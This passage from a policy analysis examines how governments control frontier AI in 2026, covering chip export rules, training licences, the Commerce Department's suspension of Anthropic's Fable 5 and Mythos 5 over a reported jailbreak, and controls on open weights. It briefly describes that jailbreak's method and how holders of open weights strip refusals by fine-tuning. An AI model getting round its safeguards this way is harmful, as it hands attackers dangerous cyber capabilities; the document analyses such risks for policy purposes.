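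Most of this checking is paperwork that suppliers and data centres do themselves. But a separate rule of January 2026, which allows some chip sales to China, requires an independent laboratory to physically examine every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The seller can ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these sales can include Nvidia's H200, and the US government planned to take a 25 per cent fee. Chinese companies can still get some advanced chips if BIS approves the sale.

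If BIS refuses a licence, the supplier can't lawfully ship the chips. Chips already in a data centre keep working, however, so BIS relies largely on threats to restrict future supplies. Operators that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence could "face future export restrictions". The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower export-control status. These threats should work well on an operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less well on one that has stopped buying American hardware.

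The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, such as when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

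BIS said in guidance of 1 December that some operators already providing covered services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it would review requests case by case. The restrictions may already be affecting Chinese developers. Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule, according to Lin. One of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Such a delay would add roughly two to four months to a lag that is four to eight months by most measurements.

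The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported Zhipu's delay, so it probably wasn't the original cause. Data centres may have started turning away Chinese customers before they had to, or Zhipu may have had trouble with the model. The warning that Moonshot's major releases could be more than a year apart assumes that the company loses all its overseas computing, which BIS could prevent by granting some licences. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do.

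### Chinese-made chips

The rule will matter less if Chinese developers can train on chips made in China. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, called the American measures a "total lockdown" in the short term, but also a huge boost to the switch to domestic chips.

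A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. If a Chinese chip were a third as fast as the one in the table, and frequent faults cut its utilisation in training from 40 to 30 per cent, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 580,000 chips instead of 145,000. China would have to manufacture and power the extra chips, and keep a much larger system working for 100 days.

It isn't clear that China can do this yet. Triolo said that the Chinese chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be the best evidence, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not yet released the models they announced.

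The United States is also trying to limit Chinese production. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong was expected to take over some production of Huawei's AI chips from SMIC, another Chinese manufacturer. The Commerce Department wrote to American manufacturers to ban some supplies to Hua Hong, though in April it was unclear how many companies and factories the ban covered. BIS has also tried to discourage use of the finished chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

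These measures could slow China down, but each successful Chinese chip weakens the November rule, because BIS's threat to withhold American chips works only on companies that still need them.

### Training spread over many sites

Controls on large data centres would also be less effective if developers could train frontier models across many small ones. Companies already connect several of their own data centres for a single training run. Dividing a run does little to hide it, because a run of 145,000 chips split among ten sites still needs 14,500 chips and about 20 megawatts at each. The November rule also counts linked sites together.

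Training a model over the ordinary internet, on equipment owned by many different people, would be much harder to supervise. It is also much harder to do, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

The largest completed run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026. They trained its 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion fragments of text. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each fragment, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The internet run therefore used around a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run from the year before.

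In May 2025 the US company Nous Research announced a more ambitious plan to train a model with 40 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens over the internet. This would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the estimate for training Grok 4. For now, internet training does not threaten a state's ability to monitor frontier developers. But if the state lowered its threshold to around 10²⁴ FLOP, internet training could make that threshold harder to enforce, because volunteers could together reach that level without any one of them owning enough chips to attract attention.

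### Running and adapting existing models

Chip controls are weakest once a capable model's weights are public. Amazon's Ergo, at about 1.1 terabytes, fits in the memory of 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so anyone with two ordinary eight-chip servers could run it. A company renting just under 750 chips could run about 50 copies.

Adapting a model also takes far less computing than creating one. Ergo uses 55 billion weights at a time, so fine-tuning it on a billion fragments of text would take about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/300,000 of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A single chip could do that much arithmetic in ten days, although the developer would need many more chips to hold the model in memory during fine-tuning.

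Jia Zijian, who founded the Chinese education company Inspired AI, told AFP that the new restrictions had barely affected firms like his. Most of them don't train their own models, and the rest don't need the most advanced chips. A downloaded model can thus support a large market of products in a country short of chips.

Chips still limit how widely people can use a model. If each copy of Ergo needs 14 chips, then 10,000 copies need 140,000, almost as many as the largest training run in the table. This limit matters if the danger comes from large numbers of AI agents working at once, or if a developer wants thousands of AI researchers to speed up its own work, but much less if one copy could do serious harm.

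### What a domestic licence would add

Export rules control where chips go and which foreign companies may use them, but not what an American company trains in Texas for American customers. A domestic licence for large training runs would cover that training. A developer would apply before starting a run, stating how much compute it planned to use, where the chips were and what safety tests it would carry out. Officials could approve the run, attach conditions or refuse.

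To enforce the licence, officials could combine the developer's chip count with electricity records and reports from cloud companies. If a developer declared a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but had 145,000 chips available for 100 days, it would have enough computing power for a run 50 times larger. It might have a good explanation, such as serving millions of customers. To check, officials would need to see records of what the chips had been doing, and those records contain some of the company's most valuable secrets. A company refused a licence could also use its chips for smaller runs or to improve an existing model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A licence that covered only new base models would not have applied to those improvements.

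A domestic training licence would have to cover American companies' training runs abroad as well as runs inside the United States. The November rule lets American companies receive chips at data centres in Malaysia or Brazil without the new country licence, so a company that failed to get a domestic licence could otherwise move its run there.

The effect on independent developers would depend on the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, which very few companies could afford. In the earlier example, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. A run of that size costs about $5 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. A state that wanted to withhold the capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would have to license all of them, even though none had moved any closer to the frontier.

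## Control of who may use a hosted model

A government can restrict access to a finished model more easily than it can supervise training, as long as the developer hasn't released the weights. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers the developer controls, so an order to one company affects all its customers at once. The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026 and withdrew it 18 days later.

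### The Anthropic case, April to June 2026

Anthropic was already restricting access to its strongest model before the government stepped in. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government. It called the programme Project Glasswing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains that the partners were supposed to strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available.

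An early draft of a White House executive order would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. A May draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, though some people in the industry wanted only 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump rejected that draft and on 2 June signed one that allowed up to 30 days.

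Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' cyber skills to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government early access to such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

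Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with safeguards that made it suitable for the public. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. It couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for all customers.

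The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that a specified export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department sends these letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern sales to particular customers, but this one covered foreign nationals everywhere.

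A second letter from Commerce on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later Commerce ended the order for both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

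| Date | Action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic announces both models | Open to the public | Vetted customers |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign nationals' access | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some partners | Off | On for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | Anthropic may restore public access | No licence needed, but Anthropic still vets customers |

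Press accounts disagree about whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted after 30 June. The government's licence requirement ended for both models, but Anthropic has limited its Mythos models to vetted customers, so most people still couldn't use Mythos 5 in July. The accounts can both be right if one describes the government's order and the other describes Anthropic's own limits on access.

### Why the order shut out Americans too

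According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order excluded everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and every organisation incorporated abroad. An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves nationality. A service that relied on location would admit a Canadian engineer visiting Seattle, whom the order excluded, and block an American student in Paris, who was still entitled to use the model.

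Business customers are even harder to check. They usually connect their own software to a model and send requests under the company's account, so Anthropic knows which company sent a request but may not know which person did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, used Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic could have confirmed that Legion was American and still have supplied the model to foreign nationals.

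A developer could ask every user for a passport or residence permit, but even a small error rate could shut out many legitimate users. Anthropic described its model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 200 million of them sent in documents and the checking software wrongly refused 1 per cent, so that two million people lost access they were entitled to. If they all complained and each complaint took an employee ten minutes, clearing the complaints would take about 170 employees a full year. The error rate and handling time are invented, but any developer that screened the public would need some way to correct mistakes.

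The checks would also be weakest against the users who worry governments most. A foreign intelligence service could borrow or buy an American's account, while an ordinary user in Toronto probably wouldn't try. Anthropic has nevertheless prepared for checks like these. Mondaq reports that the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

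### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce based it on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement that act, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

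The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, so it is poorly suited to a worldwide order. Commerce used it to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that. The firm does accept that the risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do in a cyberattack.

The provision on interim controls applies to "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The Commerce Department didn't identify the other item. It had also never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

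Even if a model is controlled technology, Anthropic may not be exporting it when the model answers a user's question, because the user receives text and the weights stay on the server. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. The proposed Remote Access Security Act is also some evidence that many legislators think BIS currently lacks power over remote access, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

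Commerce also needed a legal theory for restricting access by foreign nationals inside the United States. Export law offers the "deemed export", which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. The difficulty is showing that access to a hosted model is a "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares a hosted model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

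Commerce could answer that a hosted model reveals more than ordinary software does, because rivals can use its answers for distillation, as Anthropic has complained. This argument is serious, but the regulations exempt object code, which carries a similar risk. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so it would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to bar a foreign lawyer from asking one question.

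In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's legal authority plausible. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, he has suggested elsewhere that a single answer might count as technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. That reading avoids the problem with "release", since Anthropic certainly releases its answers to users. But Commerce required a licence for the models as a whole, so the requirement also covered harmless answers. The order's legal basis was probably strongest for those Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, because giving them access to the weights probably does release the technology.

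Legion sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built its platform on, and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

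No court ruled on these arguments. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. That is understandable, since it will want the same officials' goodwill when it releases its next model, but it means the developers best placed to test the government's power in court have a reason not to.

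BIS's November rule on data centres also leaves the question open. It covers exported chips and servers and attaches conditions to their later use, whereas the June order was not tied to a shipment of physical goods. In mid-November, WilmerHale still described the Remote Access Security Act as a proposal. A developer that received a similar letter from Commerce in December would therefore face the same legal uncertainty as Anthropic did.

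### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company prompted the order by telling senior officials that researchers had found one. The jailbreak supposedly let the model find unknown vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them.

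Officials had good reason to take this seriously. Mythos Preview had already shown what the underlying technology could do, and Fable 5's safeguards were the main thing keeping the public from using those skills. If a jailbreak removed the safeguards completely, officials who waited for proof of harm would probably act too late. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in calling any flaw minor, but it concedes that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous skills.

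Anthropic replied that nobody had found one yet. It had spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers. The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

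If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, switching off Fable 5 did not make this technique any harder for an attacker to use. Giving both models the same code and comparing the results would be an easy way to check. But the public accounts conflict even on simpler points. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Both statements could be true if Anthropic declined to fix something it considered harmless.

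Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses. That argument is persuasive only if the government applies one standard to all models. The government could reasonably tolerate a narrow jailbreak in a model with ordinary cyber skills and act on the same jailbreak in a much more dangerous one. But it would then have to explain where it draws the line, which Commerce did not do.

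The order's terms are harder to defend than the concern behind it. A jailbreak works equally well for Americans, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Toronto lost it. The order also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues for this reason that the shutdown did not improve safety. That slightly overstates the case, since nobody outside knows what else the jailbreak could have done. But the government seems to have accepted part of the argument, because the first customers to get Mythos 5 back were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

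A pause of a few days to examine the report would have been reasonable. Keeping Fable 5 off for 18 days is much harder to justify on the public evidence, though officials may have known more than they disclosed. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that at least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to the government with concerns about its actions.

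Few of the people involved objected to the government having some power of this kind. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the order. In its reply to the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, but complained that Commerce had followed no such process.

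### How a voluntary review becomes binding

The executive order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June are legally consistent, though they look contradictory. Section 3(c) prevents officials from reading the voluntary review as a licensing scheme, but it doesn't remove powers that Commerce already has, or believes it has, under export law. A developer can therefore lawfully refuse the review, release its model, and receive an is-informed letter in the same week.

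A developer deciding whether to take part can compare the two costs. Let D be the days of sales it loses to the review and S the days it would lose to a shutdown. Let p₀ be the chance of a shutdown if it refuses the review and p₁ the chance if it takes part. Taking part is worthwhile when

(p₀ − p₁) × S > D

If the review takes 30 days and a shutdown would last 18 days, as Anthropic's did, the review is never worthwhile on this measure. But nobody knew on 12 June how long the shutdown would last. A developer that feared a 200-day shutdown should accept the review if it lowers the risk of a shutdown by more than 15 percentage points. It might accept the review for a smaller reduction in risk, because a recall after launch also breaks the products customers built on the model.

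Whether cooperating is worthwhile for developers depends on how much it protects them, and Anthropic's experience was discouraging. Commerce acted against the company even though it had given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials on the model's safeguards. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to recalls. The threat of a licence order might therefore lead developers to take part in the review but be more careful about what they reveal.

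On 26 June, two weeks after the order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it limited the release to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Combs reports that OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it didn't want such releases to become a long-term arrangement. The quoted wording suggests that OpenAI picked the partners and then told the government who they were.

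The government's role seemed to have grown by mid-July, when CNBC reported that the White House was dictating access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, now required government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but after the June order a developer might well have agreed to a list it disliked even if nobody had threatened it.

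Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out of the review may also be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or early access to other developers' models. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that once most developers take part, others will treat participation as the standard of care, and a company that stays out will have to explain why.

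The administration finished the review framework by the beginning of August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still confidential in September, and that companies didn't have to disclose the results of a review or whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

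The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The administration had reportedly rejected several unreleased models, which suggests that the review had become a barrier to some releases. Its request to pause the encryption work went further, because it concerned research that might never have become a product. No new law or published rule required either the review or the pause.

### What choosing the users would take

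Anthropic switched its models off in one evening, but choosing who may use a model takes longer because somebody has to set criteria, check applicants against them and deal with mistakes. The government avoided most of this work on 26 June by exempting a short list of organisations. Officials can examine a few dozen companies one by one, and each company can keep track of its own staff, but this method would not work for the public.

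The rules for joining the whitelist were unclear in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access could help a security company find flaws before its competitors do, or help a bank fix flaws in its own systems. Ropes & Gray warns that the framework may in effect sort companies into tiers, with some getting the most capable models earlier than others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use the list against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic could expect to be one of those companies, since it was already suing the Defense Department over its designation as a supply-chain risk.

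A company that fails to get on the list has little recourse. The executive order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. The criteria aren't public, so a rejected applicant can't show that it meets them. Legion's lawsuit is the closest any customer has come to an appeal, and it ended only because the government had already reversed its decision. The letters Commerce used to restore Anthropic's models are private, so the next developer can't use them to learn what would satisfy officials.

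Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could make the rules clearer within existing law by putting models above a stated technical threshold into 0Y521, an export classification for items it has not yet classified permanently. Developers would then know before launch whether they needed a licence. However, the NSA has some reason to keep its threshold classified. Publishing a cyber test would reveal to other governments which skills the NSA worries about, and a developer could train a model to score just below the limit. Officials could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and a route of appeal while keeping the test secret.

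War on the Rocks proposes a permanent institution that would apply the same process to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and any other developer whose model raised similar concerns. This would address an odd feature of the June order, which covered Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5. The institution would also give officials a source of technical evidence other than the developer and its rivals.

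Bills in Congress address other parts of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models in an emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Anthropic evidently had that ability in June. The AI Incident Reporting Act might have made more difference, because a written report would at least have given both sides the same facts to argue about. The act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to Commerce within seven days, and Commerce to notify Congress of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

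Anthropic still divides its customers in much the same way, with Fable 5.2 open to anyone and Mythos 5.2 mainly for verified organisations. If officials approve the list of Mythos customers, they have taken over part of the choice of whom to serve, which is one of the decisions that make a developer independent. Anthropic still decides what to train and sells its main model to the public. Officials can influence its choice of customers because Anthropic has to keep running the model for each customer on its own computers. A developer that publishes its weights has no customer list for officials to approve.

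## Control of published model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government acting through it can decide who uses the model. Amazon can close a customer's account on its cloud service, but it can't switch off a copy of Ergo that somebody downloaded on 1 December and moved to a private server. Officials who wanted every copy deleted would have to find everyone who holds one, in any country, and get them to delete it.

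### Why publication is hard to undo

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but people kept sharing them.

Recalling a popular model today would be much harder. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. They are the base of about 40 per cent of new derivative models (altered versions of somebody else's model) on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. An order to delete Qwen would have to cover all those derivatives, many of which have other names.

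People who hold the weights can also remove the safeguards. The developer of a hosted model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening programs and, with a little more work, remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes several tiers of openness according to risk, cites both this weakness and the inability to recall published weights. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 in June over one reported jailbreak, but an attacker with the weights of an equally capable model wouldn't need a jailbreak.

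Hardware is the remaining obstacle to running a published model, and it is a smaller one than it seems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte each, they fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a user would need at least five eight-chip servers. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost $80 an hour, or about $700,000 a year. Few individuals could pay that, but a criminal group that needed the model for one week would pay about $13,000.

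### What the weights leave out

Besides the training-data description that Mozilla found missing, open-weight releases may lack training scripts and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, lists both among the things outsiders need for full collaboration. Without them, a user can't go back and correct a mistake in pre-training.

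Access to a model's published weights also doesn't guarantee access to a successor. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, so it relies on Moonshot much as Cognition does.

A large service needs far more computing power than a private copy. Suppose, as an illustration, that each five-server copy of Kimi K3 could answer 500 people at once. Serving a million people at once would then take 2,000 copies running on 80,000 chips and cost about $1.4 billion a year. As with Ergo, chip controls can limit mass use much more easily than use by a small group with one copy.

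### Where a state can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the ban would bind. A government can try to stop a developer from publishing weights, a website from distributing copies, a cloud company from running them, or an agency from buying products that contain them. It can also make any of these organizations liable for harm.

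A state has the most power over model weights before publication, while the developer holds the only copies. It can require tests, ask for a delay or forbid the release, and only one company has to comply. The tests should cover the model without its safeguards, including after hostile fine-tuning, because some users will run it that way. The Commerce Department could also send the developer an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Its legal position might be stronger than in June, since Mayer Brown contrasts the new claim over a model with earlier controls on weights and source code. But Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

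This control does not apply to foreign developers. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro almost four weeks before Ergo came out, and Kimi scored higher on Raschka's index. If American officials had stopped Ergo's release, Americans could have downloaded the stronger Chinese model instead. Blocking an American release keeps a capability from the public only if no foreign open-weight model already has it.

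Most people get weights from a few websites, so an order for Hugging Face to remove a model would affect many users at once. It would remove the easiest copy to find, along with the instructions and modified versions that make the model convenient to use. That might deter a small business, but it wouldn't stop someone from using ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, or a file-sharing network where users send files directly to one another. A website can automatically reject exact copies of a banned file, but slightly changing a few weights produces a different file that works just as well.

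A government could forbid cloud companies from running certain models. This would matter most to businesses that rent their computing power. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, so an order to those providers would quickly end Airbnb's use of the models.

The order would be harder to enforce when customers rent bare chips and install their own software. The provider can measure how much memory and power a customer uses, but it might have to inspect the customer's private files to tell Kimi from another large model. A company could avoid the order by using its own servers, or by using a foreign cloud unless the United States threatened the foreign provider's chip supply. Attaching conditions to chips has some precedent. National Law Review reports that under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, cloud companies that receive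 the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

A government can set procurement rules for its own agencies without claiming power over private users, and it can do so quickly. In February 2026 the US president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though a court blocked parts of the action a month later. If a similar rule covered products sold to the government, contractors would have to comply too, and some would probably drop a banned model altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of their products.

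Procurement rules do not cover purely private use. Agencies can also break them by accident, because a supplier may not say which model its product uses.

A liability law could make developers, hosts or businesses pay when a published model causes harm. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Companies with money to lose would then have a reason to test a model, buy insurance or choose a different model. Liability would have less effect on a foreign developer with no American assets, and almost none on an anonymous attacker.

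Liability also gives small companies too little reason to worry about very large harms. A company worth $100 million could pay at most 1 per cent of the cost of a $10 billion disaster. If someone else has fine-tuned the model, a court would have to decide how much of the harm was the original developer's fault.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The US government has tried once to control advanced weights as a class. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an export classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models because the bureau was worried about theft.

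The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and BIS would normally refuse. Companies in 18 countries and territories that BIS considered low-risk, including Japan and France, could use an exception if they met its conditions. The control also covered weights that foreign developers had trained abroad in data centres built around American AI chips.

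The table shows how the rule would have treated a closed model above the threshold.

| What the developer did | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|
| Sent the weights to a Brazilian company | Required, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Sent the weights to a Japanese company in Japan | Exception available, with conditions |
| Let a Brazilian company use the model over a network | No new requirement |
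| Published the weights online | Not required |

The Brazilian company could therefore have downloaded for free the same file that the developer couldn't send it privately. BIS said it was following its general practice for open-weight models and cited a July 2024 report in which another Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring such models before restricting them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls.

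Exempting published weights makes more sense if the purpose was to protect secrets. Secure storage rules can reduce theft of a file that only a few people hold, but they have no purpose once anyone can download it. However, BIS also wanted to keep the most advanced models from countries it distrusted, and a control that ends when the developer publishes the weights can't do that.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* adds that the exemption gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to develop open models. Publishing a model trained on American chips would free its weights from American control. Nobody found out how strong this incentive was. A developer hoping to sell access to its model would probably have preferred to apply for a licence, but a government-funded project might well have published its weights.

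Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the main provisions, and the Commerce Department abandoned the rule that week. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", imposed burdensome requirements and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The department announced that it would not enforce the rule but left its text in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, as Pillsbury explains.

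Until November 2026, officials could therefore have revived the weights control without writing a new rule. The National Law Review reports that November's rule on overseas data centres removed the classification and the provision on weights trained abroad. A future administration that wanted a general control on weights would have to write a new rule.

### American policy on Chinese open-weight models

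The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models in early December 2026. Officials had discussed several measures since Kimi K3 appeared in July. Some suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers that it found had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Reuters later reported that officials had not restricted or punished any of them.

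Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that Beijing takes advantage of this. Sanctions on Moonshot could still hurt its business by making American companies unwilling to deal with it, but they wouldn't delete the copies of its Kimi models already in use.

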